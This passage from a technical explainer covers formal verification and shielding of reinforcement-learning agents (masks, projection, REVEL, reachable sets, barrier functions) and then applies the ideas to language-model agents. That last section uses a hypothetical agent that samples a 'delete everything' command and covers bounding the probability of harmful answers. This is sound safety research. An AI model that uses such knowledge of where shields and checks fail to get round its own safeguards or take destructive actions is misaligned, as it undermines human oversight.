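The differences grow when the network gives the unsafe action a high probability. If forward has a probability of 0.9, left 0.09 and right 0.01, the mask raises left to 0.9 and right to 0.1. Random replacement raises them to 0.54 and 0.46, so the robot explores more but makes less use of what it has learned about the two turns.

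The shield has to be the last step before execution. Suppose a shield reduces an excessive speed to the limit of 1.0 and the training code then adds Gaussian noise. The robot would break the limit in half of these cases.

### Projection and truncated distributions

For a single continuous action with one unbroken safe range, projection is the same as clipping to a range that depends on the state. With several action values, such as speed and steering, a solver finds the safe action closest to the proposed one.

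Truncating the distribution is closer to masking. In the earlier speed example, with a mean of 0.8, a standard deviation of 0.1 and a limit of 1.0, projection moves the 2.3% of draws above the limit to exactly 1.0. Truncation redraws until the speed is within the limit, which spreads that 2.3% over the permitted speeds in proportion to their original probability. Redrawing can be slow if the network assigns most of its probability to unsafe speeds. With a mean of 1.2, for example, the robot would need about 44 draws on average.

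Krasowski and colleagues propose a simpler mask for continuous actions, which rescales the whole action range to fit the safe range. If steering runs from −1 to 1 and only values between −0.4 and 0.4 are safe, −1 becomes −0.4. Actions that were already safe change too, so 0.3 becomes 0.12. The method also requires the two ranges to have the same centre, so the designers may have to exclude some safe actions to make the centres match.

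A gap in the safe range can also leave two safe actions equally close to the network's proposal. In the earlier example, an obstacle blocks steering values between −0.3 and 0.3. If the network proposes 0, both edges of the gap are equally close, and a tiny change in the proposal decides which way the robot turns. Projection methods usually avoid this by assuming that the safe set has no gaps or dents, which makes the nearest safe action unique.

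### Which action gets the credit?

Suppose the sampling robot selects forward, the shield makes it turn left instead, and the result has an advantage of 1. If training credits the selected action, the gradient is +0.91 for forward, −0.67 for left and −0.24 for right. The network becomes more likely to propose driving at the wall, because training credits that proposal with the good result of the shield's left turn.

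Crediting the executed action, left, avoids this, but the training data then contain more left turns than the policy would have sampled. Algorithms such as DQN can learn from actions another rule chose, whereas PPO assumes the actions came from its own recent policy.

A third option is to credit the selected action but subtract a penalty whenever the shield intervenes. With a penalty of 2, the advantage in the example falls to −1, and the agent becomes less likely to select forward.

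Krasowski and colleagues tested these options on a pendulum and on a simulated quadrotor that flies in a vertical plane. They used TD3, SAC, DQN and two versions of PPO, with ten training runs each. Every protected agent stayed safe, while the unprotected ones still violated the constraints after their training levelled off. On the quadrotor, replacement with random safe actions earned the highest average reward of the three groups. Replacement and projection both worked best with the penalty added, which gave them higher rewards than the unprotected agents' average and the fewest interventions. Crediting the executed action helped projection but lowered the reward with replacement.

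These results are weaker evidence against masking in general. The continuous agents used the rescaling mask, which changes safe actions too. The researchers also measured "interventions" for masks by the size of the safe action set rather than by how often the shield changed an action.

Projection makes the credit problem harder because many proposals lead to the same executed action. With a speed limit of 1.0, proposals of 1.1, 1.5 and 3 all become 1.0 and earn the same reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing and compares two ways of training with projection.

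The designers can treat the projection as part of the environment. The critic then estimates the value of the proposed speed. A perfect critic would give every proposed speed above 1.0 the same value, so the actor would get no signal to slow down, although small errors in the critic may still produce such a signal.

Alternatively, the designers can treat the projection as the policy's last layer. The critic then evaluates only executed speeds, and the gradient passes back through the projection. For any proposed speed above the limit, the executed speed is 1.0, so the derivative is zero however good the critic is. When an action has several values, only the part of the gradient perpendicular to the safety boundary becomes zero.

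Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, both designs have the same optimal values, so the difference lies in how well agents learn. When they trained TD3 agents, the designs performed about equally on a pendulum, but placing the projection in the environment worked clearly better on a quadrotor, a navigation task and a building's energy system. The two designs gave the same results for A2C, a policy-gradient algorithm that samples its actions and whose critic estimates the value of states only.

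Penalties helped here as well. A common one is w × (distance between the proposed and executed actions)². With w = 1, the penalty is 0.25 for a proposal of 1.5 and 4 for a proposal of 3, so training again favours the slower speed. When the projection was part of the policy, the researchers tried two remedies: a penalty on each decision and a second critic that predicts future penalties. The better of the two matched or beat the penalised environment design on every task. This comparison gave the policy design an advantage, because it set the better of two results against a single result. The policy design also needed 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

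### REVEL: verifying the shield inside the training loop

A fixed shield can be too cautious, because its designers build it before the agent has learned anything. In *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020) present REVEL, which improves the shield during training. Verifying the agent's neural network after every update would take too long, since the leading tools they tried failed to verify any network from their tasks within half an hour. REVEL therefore verifies a simpler policy and uses it as the shield.

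The combined policy has a neural network f, a shield g and a set of states φ. It selects

f(x), if every state that this action could lead to lies in φ; otherwise g(x).

The set φ must contain all starting states and no unsafe ones, and the shield must never lead out of it, even in the worst case. Every action therefore keeps the agent inside φ, whichever policy chose it. Training starts with a hand-built safe shield and repeats three steps:

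1. REVEL trains a network to imitate the current shield.
2. Ordinary policy-gradient updates improve the network, while the shield and φ stay the same.
3. REVEL builds a new shield that imitates the improved policy, and proves that it is safe.

The shield consists of linear rules, each covering one part of the state space. To improve the shield, REVEL splits a part in two and fits a new rule to each half. It accepts only rules it can prove safe, so every policy used during training is safe, even though REVEL never verifies the network itself.

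The researchers compared REVEL with DDPG, whose reward included a penalty for safety violations, and with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), an algorithm designed for safe exploration. DDPG and CPO each broke the safety rules on eight of the ten tasks. The table shows their average violations per training run on six tasks, and the share of REVEL's training time spent updating the shield.

| Task | DDPG violations | CPO violations | REVEL time spent on the shield |
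|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy road | 1,130.4 | 8,526.4 | 93.0% |
| Car racing | 4,956.2 | 22.4 | 78.5% |
| Pendulum | 92.4 | 9,906 | 8.0% |
| Adaptive cruise control | 4 | 673 | 4.9% |
| Obstacle | 12.4 | 1.0 | 86.5% |
| Road | 0 | 0 | 90.8% |

REVEL's proof rules out such violations if its model of the environment is correct. The researchers built a worst-case model by hand for each task, replacing functions that the verifier could not handle with upper and lower bounds. The proof can take a long time even where it makes no visible difference. On the "road" task, the shield updates took 9,401 seconds, though neither of the other algorithms committed any violations.

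REVEL performed about as well as DDPG or better on seven tasks, and it beat a version of itself with a fixed shield on four. In cruise control, the fixed shield made the car slow down early, while REVEL closed the gap to the car ahead faster and still avoided a crash. In the theoretical analysis, the bound on REVEL's regret grows with the probability that the shield acts, because the network learns nothing useful from an action it did not choose. This suggests that a better shield helps by acting less often.

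Jin, Tian and colleagues also verify during training in *Trainify*, but they guarantee only that the finished policy satisfies every property. As in the abstract training described earlier, the agent receives boxes of states instead of exact states. After each round, a model checker tests the policy, and if a property fails, the program splits the boxes where it failed and trains again. Because policies from earlier rounds may violate some properties, the method suits training in a simulator, where a crash does no damage, but not exploration on a real robot.

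### Running the shield only where the network may fail

Checking every action can also be too slow for a deployed robot. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) reduces this delay by identifying in advance where a trained agent needs its shield.

In one study, researchers trained more than 250 PPO agents on each of two navigation tasks and kept the five best for each. On the simpler task, Particle World, these five agents had no collisions in 100 random trials, but a verifier found unsafe behaviour in all of them. In a further comparison, their collision rates were 0.21% to 0.62% without a shield and zero with one. The shield changed only 5% to 11% of the actions, but checking every action made an episode 31 to 40 times slower.

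The method has five steps:

1. ε-ProVe, one of the approximate tools described earlier, divides the input space into regions that are probably safe and regions that may be unsafe.
2. Marabou checks the probably safe regions and reclassifies any that contain a counterexample.
3. A clustering program merges the unsafe regions, of which Particle World had about 60,000 per agent. The merged regions may include some safe states, which costs time but not safety.
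4. A solver tries to describe the merged regions with a shorter formula.
5. The robot runs the shield only when its current input lies in one of these regions.

The researchers left out the fourth step when measuring running time because it made the program slightly slower. The table gives the range across the five agents for each task. "Slowdown" compares an episode with the shield to one without it.

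| Task | Slowdown with a full shield | Decisions that use the guided shield | Slowdown with the guided shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 31–40 times | 29–45% | 13–22 times |
| Mapless Navigation | 4.4–4.8 times | 1–62% | 1.5–3.6 times |

For Particle World, the Marabou checks took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per agent on a computer cluster. For Mapless Navigation, the researchers skipped them to save time, so that row has only a probabilistic guarantee.

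The method doesn't yet make exploration safe, because it analyses a finished network. During training, each update could make a region unsafe after the robot has stopped using the shield there. Corsi and colleagues leave applying the method during training to future work.

The check in the second step also has to match how the robot selects actions. If the robot samples its actions, checking only the greedy action is not enough to justify switching off the shield. The engineers could instead keep a simple mask active everywhere, or accept a small, proven upper bound on the probability that the robot chooses forward.

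### Penalties reduce violations but don't exclude them

Many training methods use neither a mask nor a shield, but penalise unsafe behaviour so that the agent learns to avoid it. The penalty is usually a fixed amount per collision, but it can also be calculated from a verification property. When the robot enters a state that the property covers, the program draws random inputs that satisfy the pre-condition and counts how many make "forward" the highest-scoring action. The larger this share, the larger the penalty. The agent therefore gets information about similar dangerous states without visiting them.

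Researchers tested this penalty with PPO on a simulated Turtlebot. With 100 samples, the program estimated an average violation rate of 76.0% for partly trained agents, compared with 76.5% from ProVe. The estimate took about 0.05 seconds instead of more than two and a half minutes, fast enough to use during training. The table shows how the trained agents performed in an environment they had not seen. Lagrangian PPO automatically adjusts the weight of the penalty to keep the average cost below a limit.

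| Training method | Goals reached | Collision cost | Estimated violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a penalty | 10.0 | 52.0 | 63.7 |
| PPO with a collision penalty | 6.4 | 25.5 | 29.2 |
| PPO with a violation penalty | 7.7 | 17.9 | 18.8 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 2.5 | 18.2 | 19.5 |

The violation penalty cut the collision cost by about two thirds, but the agents also reached about a quarter fewer goals. It beat the collision penalty on all three measures. In ProVe's checks of the trained agents, the violation summed over three properties fell from 1.00 to 0.31 with moving obstacles, but only from 1.24 to 1.11 with fixed ones.

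None of these figures is zero, and they describe agents after training. A penalty applies only after the agent has acted unsafely, so it can't rule out the first collision or any later one. The DDPG agents in the REVEL experiments also had a penalty in their reward and still violated the safety rules thousands of times on some tasks. Penalties can't replace a shield, but they work well alongside one by reducing how often it has to act.

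### What the guarantee depends on

Like a proof, a mask covers only the actions that the designers have marked as unsafe. It also depends on the sensors. If the mask removes the forward action whenever the measured distance ahead is at most 0.05, a reading of 0.06 leaves that action available even if the true distance is 0.04. If the designers know that readings can be wrong by up to 0.02, they can raise the threshold to 0.07, but the mask will then sometimes block a harmless move.

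Krasowski and colleagues allow this kind of error in their definition of a provably safe action. The safety function may reject a safe action, but it must never accept an unsafe one. The agent may lose more reward as the function rejects more safe actions.

There must also be a safe action in every state the agent can reach. If the robot drives into a dead end where all three actions are unsafe, setting every logit to minus infinity makes the softmax divide zero by zero. Some programs use a large negative number instead, such as −10⁸, which gives all three actions the same probability, so the robot drives forward a third of the time without any error message. Engineers should test for an empty list of safe actions and provide a backup, such as an emergency stop. If stopping can also be unsafe, the safety function has to reject the earlier actions that lead to the dead end.

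Finally, the proof covers the network and the shield together, so it no longer holds if someone removes the shield at deployment. With the mask in place, decisions at the wall don't affect forward's logit there. But all states share the same weights, so updates from open corridors, where driving forward is often best, can raise it. Suppose it rises from 1 to 4. The masked robot still chooses between its two allowed actions with probabilities 0.73 and 0.27. Without the mask, it would drive forward at the wall 67% of the time if it sampled its actions, and every time if it always chose the most likely one.

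The same mistake can happen during evaluation if the program takes the highest raw logit and skips the mask. Engineers who want to deploy the network without its shield have to verify it as a new policy, under the selection rule it will use.

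## When do safe single decisions add up to a safe run?

Safe single decisions add up to a safe run if every allowed action keeps the agent in a set of states where it again has an allowed action, and the proof covers that whole set. Otherwise an agent can obey a rule at every step and still crash, because the rule may only start to apply when it is too late to avoid the crash. Checking this condition requires multi-step verification, which needs a model of the environment.

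### The invariance argument

Let S be a set of states and A(s) the set of actions that the rule allows in state s. A run is safe if four conditions hold:

1. The run starts in S, and S contains no failure states, such as collisions.
2. From every state in S, every allowed action leads back into S, whatever the environment does.
3. Every state in S has at least one allowed action.
4. The verified pre-condition covers S, so the agent selects an allowed action in every state in S.

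The proof is by induction. The first state is in S. If the state at step t is in S, the agent selects an allowed action (condition 4), so the state at step t + 1 is also in S (condition 2). Every state in the run is therefore in S, however long the run lasts, and none of them is a failure.

A set that the agent can never leave in this way is called an invariant. Only condition 4 concerns the network, and it is an ordinary step-wise check. Condition 3 follows from condition 4, but engineers should check condition 3 first, because no agent can satisfy condition 4 if some state in S has no allowed action.

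The argument covers only the moments when the agent makes a decision, but a fast vehicle could hit something between decisions. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) therefore uses two sets for each action: the states the system can be in at the next decision, and all the states it can pass through on the way.

### A braking rule that allows a crash

Suppose a vehicle is travelling towards a fixed obstacle at v = 10 m/s and can brake at b = 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/(2b), or 10 m. The designers forbid accelerating within 5 m of an obstacle, and a verifier proves that the agent obeys this rule at every decision. But if the vehicle is still travelling at 10 m/s when it is 5 m away, it will hit the obstacle at about 7.1 m/s even if it brakes immediately.

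The correct rule must keep the vehicle in states where it can still stop, so its distance d from the obstacle must exceed v²/(2b). Braking preserves this condition because the distance to the obstacle and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount. Any other action reduces the margin.

Reaction time reduces it further. Suppose the agent makes a decision every 0.5 seconds and the brakes take another 0.5 seconds to respond. If the agent decides not to brake, up to T = 1 second can pass before the brakes take hold. In the worst case, the vehicle accelerates at rate a during this time. It then covers vT + aT²/2 and reaches a speed of v + aT, from which it still has to stop. The agent may therefore do something other than brake only if

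d > vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b).

At 10 m/s, with a = 2 m/s², this gives 10 + 1 + 14.4 = 25.4 m. Below that distance the agent must brake, since even coasting could use up the margin. The invariance argument also requires the state to include any command that has not yet taken effect, because a vehicle about to brake is safer than one at the same speed and distance that is about to accelerate.

The required distance depends on speed, so the network must receive the speed as an input. The boundary is also curved, whereas pre-conditions are usually boxes. For speeds between 9 and 10 m/s, engineers can use a box that covers all distances up to 25.4 m. At 9 m/s the vehicle needs only 22.1 m, so this check requires it to brake slightly too early. Boxes that cover narrower speed ranges reduce this error but require more queries.

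*Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* (Genin, Papusha and colleagues) applies the same idea to a simplified aircraft simulation. A PPO agent controls an aircraft by choosing its vertical acceleration, while an oncoming intruder aircraft tries to intercept it. A state is critical if the agent can still avoid the intruder, but only by choosing a suitable action now. If the agent chooses safely in every critical state, it avoids all collisions.

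The researchers divided the state space into 23.2 million cubes, of which about 185,000 were critical. A solver proved the agent's choices safe in 21,400 of the critical cubes, or about 12%, and found counterexamples in over 90% of the rest. Only 9.9% of randomly sampled scenarios reached a critical cube, so ordinary testing would rarely cover these decisions.

### Collisions that the ACAS Xu properties do not exclude

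The ACAS Xu properties described earlier concern single advisories. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tested whether the whole system prevents near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft at the same altitude come within 500 feet of each other. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate obedience to every advisory and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

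The method works backwards from collisions. It rounds each state to a point on a grid, runs the network on that point, and traces which earlier states could have led to the collision. It usually found a collision within a minute, and replaying these cases on the original system, without rounding, confirmed the collisions. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into danger.

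Random simulation found such cases much less reliably. With both aircraft at the same altitude, batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters contained 17 collisions on average. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and converged, the average was 0.07, or about one collision in 21 million encounters.

Bak and Tran proved safety for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes, but it applies only to a system that rounds its inputs in the way the proof assumes. It also checks for collisions only once a second, so two aircraft approaching each other at a combined 2,400 feet per second could cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran say established methods could extend the analysis to the time between checks.

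### Reachable sets

Multi-step verification often works forwards from a set of initial states. The verifier calculates bounds on the agent's actions in those states, then uses the environment model to find a set containing every possible next state. It repeats this for each step. If none of these sets contains a failure state, the agent is safe for that number of steps.

The sets can become much too large. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, the agent selects u = −0.5x, and the next state is x + u, which equals 0.5x. The true range halves at every step. A verifier that analyses the network separately keeps only the bounds on u, −0.5 and 0.5, so it calculates that the next state is between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps, its range is ±57.7, while the true range is about ±0.001. Analysing the network and the environment together avoids this because x − 0.5x is simplified to 0.5x before the verifier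 calculates the bounds.

Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, measured this effect on a system with a position and a speed, controlled by a network with two hidden layers of five neurons each. The error in the table is the area of the calculated set divided by the area of a box around sampled states, minus 1.

| Method | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|
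| Network and environment analysed separately (CL-CROWN) | 654,556 | 0.023 s |
| Analysed together (Reach-LP) | 1,590 | 0.017 s |
| Reach-LP, initial set split into 16 parts | 34 | 0.263 s |
| Analysed together with a more precise method (Reach-SDP) | 207 | 42.6 s |
| Reach-SDP, initial set split into 16 parts | 12 | 670 s |

Reach-LP with splitting gives bounds about five times tighter than Reach-SDP without splitting, and runs 150 times faster. Reach-SDP with splitting gives the tightest bounds, but takes about 2,500 times as long as Reach-LP with splitting.

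All the methods became less precise as the number of steps increased. Each step adds states that the agent cannot reach to the computed set, and the next step starts from that larger set. If each step makes the set 10% too wide and these errors multiply, after 20 steps the set is 6.7 times its correct width.

Verifiers can reduce the error added at each step by calculating several steps at once. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) calls analysis that goes one step at a time "concrete" and analysis that combines several steps "symbolic". According to *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025), combining steps gives tighter bounds because it avoids this error, but it takes more computation.

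Some growth is real. If small differences between starting states grow over time, even the exact reachable set spreads out. Nasir and Zenati (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, give the bound

distance after T steps ≤ exp(σT) × distance at the start,

where σ is the highest average rate of separation in the region. With σ = 0.1 and T = 50, a difference of 1 cm could grow to about 1.5 m. The proof requires the final state to change smoothly with the starting state. A greedy agent can violate this assumption, because its action changes abruptly where two scores cross.

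### Why these methods assume a deterministic policy

As Nasir and Zenati describe, a deterministic policy in a deterministic environment gives each state exactly one successor:

next state = T(s, π(s)),

where T is now the environment's transition rule. Each starting state therefore leads to a single run. If the agent sampled from a softmax policy, every sequence of actions would be possible, so a worst-case analysis would learn nothing from the network. Methods for sampled policies bound the probability of failure instead, as the interval method of Bacci and Parker does.

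Even with a deterministic policy, a verifier that analyzes a set of states together may have to consider several actions, because the agent can turn left in some of those states and right in others. An uncertain environment adds more possibilities.

### Invariants for unlimited time

A proof for 20 steps does not cover step 21. Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021), in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, remove this limit by looking for a step at which the agent can reach nothing new. Their method calculates sets X₀, X₁, X₂ and so on, each containing every state the agent could be in at that step. It stops with a proof when

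Xₖ lies inside the union of X₀, …, Xₖ₋₁, and none of the sets contains a failure state.

If the sets of reachable states stop growing before they include a failure, their union is an invariant, and the agent is safe for unlimited time. The bounds on these sets can be loose as long as this condition holds.

The cruise-control task shows that the shape of the sets matters. The agent either accelerates or brakes, and must not hit a car ahead that drives at a constant 28 m/s. Rectangles don't capture the distance between the cars, so they wrongly include crashes. Octagons capture the distance but also each car's position on the road, which keeps increasing, so the method never finishes. The researchers therefore designed a shape that captures the distance but not the positions.

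With this shape, the method proved 20 of 22 greedy PPO agents safe within 300 seconds each. When the distance and speed readings could be wrong by up to 0.05, it proved only five safe. Bacci and colleagues interpret this as a loss of safety, but the method cannot prove that an agent is unsafe. Some of the other 17 agents may be safe but unproven because the bounds were too loose or the calculation took too long.

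The starting region printed in the paper also appears to be wrong. It includes a car 30 m behind the one ahead and travelling 8 m/s faster. Braking at 1 m/s², the car needs 8²/2 = 32 m to match speeds, so no agent could avoid a crash from there. The researchers may have verified a different region.

The method also worked on all 11 agents for a bouncing ball and on three or four of the six for a pole on a cart, depending on the length of the time step. An alternative that first analysed the network on its own and then combined the result with the environment failed on every agent.

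### Predicate abstraction

For tasks with discrete states, a verifier can group states by whether they satisfy chosen conditions, called predicates. It then uses a solver to check whether the agent can move from one group to another. If no path leads from a starting group to an unsafe one, the agent stays safe however long it runs.

Suppose a robot moves along cells 1 to 10, starts in cell 1, 2 or 3, and must never enter cell 10. The policy moves it right in cells 1 to 3, left in cell 4 and right in cells 5 to 9, so it never gets past cell 4. The predicates "x ≤ 5" and "x ≤ 9", where x is the robot's cell, divide the cells into three groups: 1–5, 6–9 and 10. Because the verifier tracks only which group the robot is in, it joins the move from cell 5 to cell 6 to the move from cell 9 to cell 10 and reports an unsafe path. Adding "x ≤ 4" separates cell 5 from the cells the robot can reach, and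 the proof succeeds.

The false path arises because the verifier can enter a group at one state and leave it from another. A longer path passes through more groups, so this error has more chances to occur.

Vinzent's *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* applies the method to greedy policies in environments where an action can have several outcomes. The solver must repeatedly check whether the network selects a particular action in any state in a group. These checks are slow, so Vinzent first uses faster tests to rule out as many moves as possible. He reports, without giving figures, that the method can outperform listing every reachable state. The user has to supply the predicates.

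In this work, the run stops if the policy selects an unavailable action. A stopped run never reaches an unsafe state, so the policy can pass verification even if stopping would be dangerous for a real robot. Condition 3 of the invariance argument rules this out only if the designers count unavailable actions as not allowed.

### Barrier functions

A barrier function describes an invariant with a formula. It assigns each state a number B(s) such that

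- B(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state;
- B(s) > 0 for every failure state;
- if B(s) ≤ 0, then B(s′) ≤ 0 for every possible next state s′.

The induction proof then applies to the set of states where B(s) ≤ 0. In the braking example without delays, B can be the stopping distance minus the distance to the obstacle, plus a small safety margin:

B(d, v) = v²/(2b) − d + margin.

The third condition covers only one step, so the bounds do not loosen over a long run. A suitable function can be hard to find. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a solver to search for polynomial coefficients that meet the conditions. A polynomial of degree 4 in two variables has 15 coefficients. If the search fails, the system may still be safe, because a more complex function might work. The framework verifies a simpler program that imitates the network, so its proof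 does not cover the network itself.

Researchers can also train a second network to serve as the barrier function. Marzari and colleagues point out that this shifts the work of verification to proving that the learned function meets the conditions. Barrier functions can also work as shields.

### Hidden states and memory

The invariance argument concerns the true state, but the agent selects its action from an observation. If several states produce the same observation, the action must be allowed in all of them. Suppose the braking agent receives the distance but not the speed. At 20 m, it must brake if it is travelling at 10 m/s, but not at 5 m/s, where the required distance is 10.9 m. Because it cannot tell the two cases apart, it has to brake in both. Sometimes no single action is safe in every state that fits the observation, and then a memoryless agent cannot pass.

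Memory can help, because the agent can estimate its speed from the last two distance readings. If the network takes both readings as inputs, step-wise verification still works, as long as the pre-condition covers every pair of readings that can occur. A recurrent network instead stores information in a hidden state, a list of numbers it updates at each step. The same observation can then lead to different actions, so a proof must also cover the hidden state.

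A box around all possible hidden states usually includes some states that no history can produce. For example, the stored speed might be zero even though the last two readings show the vehicle moving at 10 m/s. The verifier could then report a counterexample that never occurs. Marzari and colleagues list this as an open problem. Existing methods either replace the network's memory with a finite set of states or assume the environment's behaviour is known, and both approaches may scale poorly.

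*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) makes some progress by calculating reachable sets for a recurrent network and its environment together. The calculation grows with the network, the initial set and the number of steps. To limit this growth, the method can describe some ReLUs loosely instead of exactly. It still requires a model of the environment.

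### Other agents and wrong models

Suppose two vehicles approach each other, each travelling at 10 m/s and obeying the corrected braking rule. Each treats the other as a fixed obstacle, so both may accelerate while they are just over 25.4 m apart. Together they could then need 50.8 m to stop, so they can crash even though neither breaks its own rule.

Marzari and colleagues define a cooperating team as committing a violation if at least one of its agents does, so each agent can be verified separately. These two vehicles would pass under that definition. The survey lists as an open question when separate checks are enough. In the invariance argument, each agent's environment includes the other agents, so condition 2 must hold for everything they might do. Here, the designers could double the required distance, provided both vehicles follow the same rule and have the same speed limit.

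The environment model can also be wrong. If the road is wet and the vehicle can brake at only 3 m/s², the required distance rises from 25.4 m to 35 m, and the original proof no longer rules out a crash. Designers can assume the lowest braking rate they expect, but the vehicle will then brake earlier on dry roads. Everett and colleagues' method allows for sensor errors and disturbances within known limits. Marzari and colleagues describe inaccurate models and environments that change over time as open problems.

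Idealised assumptions weaken a proof more than they weaken a counterexample. Bak and Tran found collisions even with perfect sensors and an intruder that flew straight, so sensor errors cannot be the cause. A proof under the same assumptions would not show that the aircraft is safe with noisy sensors or a manoeuvring intruder.

### Training after the proof

After training the network further, engineers have to verify it again, and the amount of work depends on the method. The first three conditions of the invariance argument do not depend on the network, so if the designers keep the same set S and the same rule, they only need to repeat the step-wise check. Reachable sets, however, depend on the agent's actions, so the verifier has to recalculate them.

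As with rounding errors, an unsafe action still cannot get the highest score after the network changes if every score has moved by less than half the margin established in the original proof. Engineers must prove that limit for the whole region, because comparing the two networks on test inputs could miss a larger change.

Repairing an agent that failed verification causes a similar problem, because changing one action can send the agent to states it never reached before, where its other decisions may be unsafe. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* presents ReachECO, which uses a failed multi-step analysis to determine how the controller has to change. It applies to controllers that choose the same action for all inputs in the same cell of a finite grid. The paper proves that the procedure always finishes, and that an exhaustive version finds a repair whenever one exists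 under its approximate model of the environment.

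## What carries over to language-model agents?

The distinction between a deterministic and a sampled policy also applies to language models. The ranking check does not carry over, because a language model chooses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, while harm depends on whole answers and their effects. Researchers therefore estimate or bound the probability of a harmful answer, and engineers can apply a fixed rule to each proposed action before it takes effect.

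### Tokens as actions

A language model trained by reinforcement learning is a policy-gradient agent with a softmax policy. Its state is the text so far, and its actions are the tokens in its vocabulary. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, is the deterministic policy. The sampled policy draws each token at random from the softmax distribution, usually after dividing the logits by a temperature T. "Temperature zero" normally means greedy decoding.

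A language-model agent can also use tools, such as programs that send emails or change a database. To call a tool, the model writes the tool's name and arguments as text, and other software carries out the call. One such action can take hundreds of tokens. The probability that the model writes the tokens t₁ to tₙ after a prompt p is

P(t₁ | p) × P(t₂ | p, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | p, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁).

### Greedy decoding can miss the most probable answer

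Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a folder, and the agent replies with a command of two tokens:

| First token | Second token | Probability of the command |
|---|---|---|
| list (0.6) | files (0.4) | 0.24 |
| list (0.6) | folders (0.3) | 0.18 |
| list (0.6) | sizes (0.3) | 0.18 |
| delete (0.4) | everything (0.9) | 0.36 |
| delete (0.4) | duplicates (0.1) | 0.04 |

Greedy decoding picks "list" and then "files", which is harmless. But the most probable full command is "delete everything", and an agent that samples at a temperature of 1 writes it 36% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 only reduces this to 30%.

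For a single choice, if the greedy action is safe, any one unsafe action has a probability below one half. For long answers, a safe greedy answer puts no such limit on the total probability of harm. If the greedy token has a probability of 0.9 at each of 20 steps, the whole greedy answer has a probability of only 12%. Knowing that this answer is harmless therefore doesn't tell us whether the answers in the other 88% of cases are.

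### Why the ranking check does not transfer

The robot's unsafe set contained a single action, forward. A token is rarely unsafe by itself, since "delete" is correct when the user wants to remove a file. The unsafe set therefore has to contain sequences of tokens, and whether a sequence is unsafe depends on its effects, because "delete everything" does no damage in an empty folder. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁶⁰ sequences of 32 tokens, far too many to list or compare.

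The pre-condition is also a problem. A box of lidar readings works as a pre-condition because similar readings describe similar situations. Engineers can draw a box around the vectors that represent a prompt's tokens, but most points in the box correspond to no text, and a paraphrase of the prompt may lie far outside it. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compared two attention heads, components that combine information from different tokens, in the small model BERT-tiny. Certificates for a region built from paraphrases distinguished the heads, but certificates for a small ball around the input did not.

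Attention also multiplies values computed from the input by one another. Like softmax, this multiplication does not fit the exact encodings for ReLU networks. Marzari and colleagues add that transformers, the networks behind most language models, take in histories of varying length, which existing methods struggle to represent. Researchers are still improving the methods, for example with tighter softmax bounds in *Vertex-Softmax* (2026), but the networks they work on are still small. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* targets models the size of BERT-tiny, which has about 4 million parameters, and GPT-2, whose smallest version has 124 million. A model with 70 billion parameters is over 500 times larger than that version of GPT-2.

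### Bounding the probability for one prompt

Verification can reach larger models if it covers one prompt instead of a region of inputs. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh et al., 2025) calculates bounds on the probability that a model's answer passes a fixed test. It builds a tree of possible answers, always extending the most probable unfinished one. It separately adds up the probabilities of the finished answers that pass and those that fail, and the remaining probability is undecided.

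In the folder example, suppose the program has finished only "delete everything", which fails, and "list files", which passes. The probability of a safe command is then at least 0.24 and at most 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. These bounds are certain, and they tighten as the program finishes more answers.

The researchers tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using 300 prompts per task with instructions designed to provoke bad answers. They classed a prompt as risky if the probability of an acceptable answer was provably below 90%, and safe if it was provably at least 90%. On a test for toxic language, 279 prompts were risky for Llama-3.3-70B and one was safe, compared with 54 risky and 142 safe for the much smaller Qwen3-4B. Each prompt took about two minutes to test.

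Across the five models, the method identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts on this test as a sampling method with the same computing budget. The comparison puts sampling at somewhat of a disadvantage, because it also had to produce bounds that hold with certainty. The budget allowed for about 78 full-length answers per prompt. An ordinary statistical estimate from that many answers would easily identify a prompt that usually produces toxic text, although only with a stated confidence.

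The bounds cover sampling at temperature 1 and answers of at most 16 or 32 tokens, depending on the task. The tree grows quickly with answer length, so a tool call of several hundred tokens may be too long to bound.

### How much greedy and sampled answers differ

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) examines a model that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The model's greedy answers suggested that it had forgotten them. Scholten et al. then sampled many answers to each question and calculated an upper confidence limit on the probability of a correct answer. This limit exceeded 10% for 38% of the questions. The true probabilities may be lower, but sampling did produce correct answers that greedy decoding had missed.

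The proposed remedy trains the model to concentrate its probability on fewer outputs for topics it should forget, and switches to greedy decoding when the model is confident. This brings the sampled policy closer to the greedy one only where needed, so answers on other topics can stay varied.

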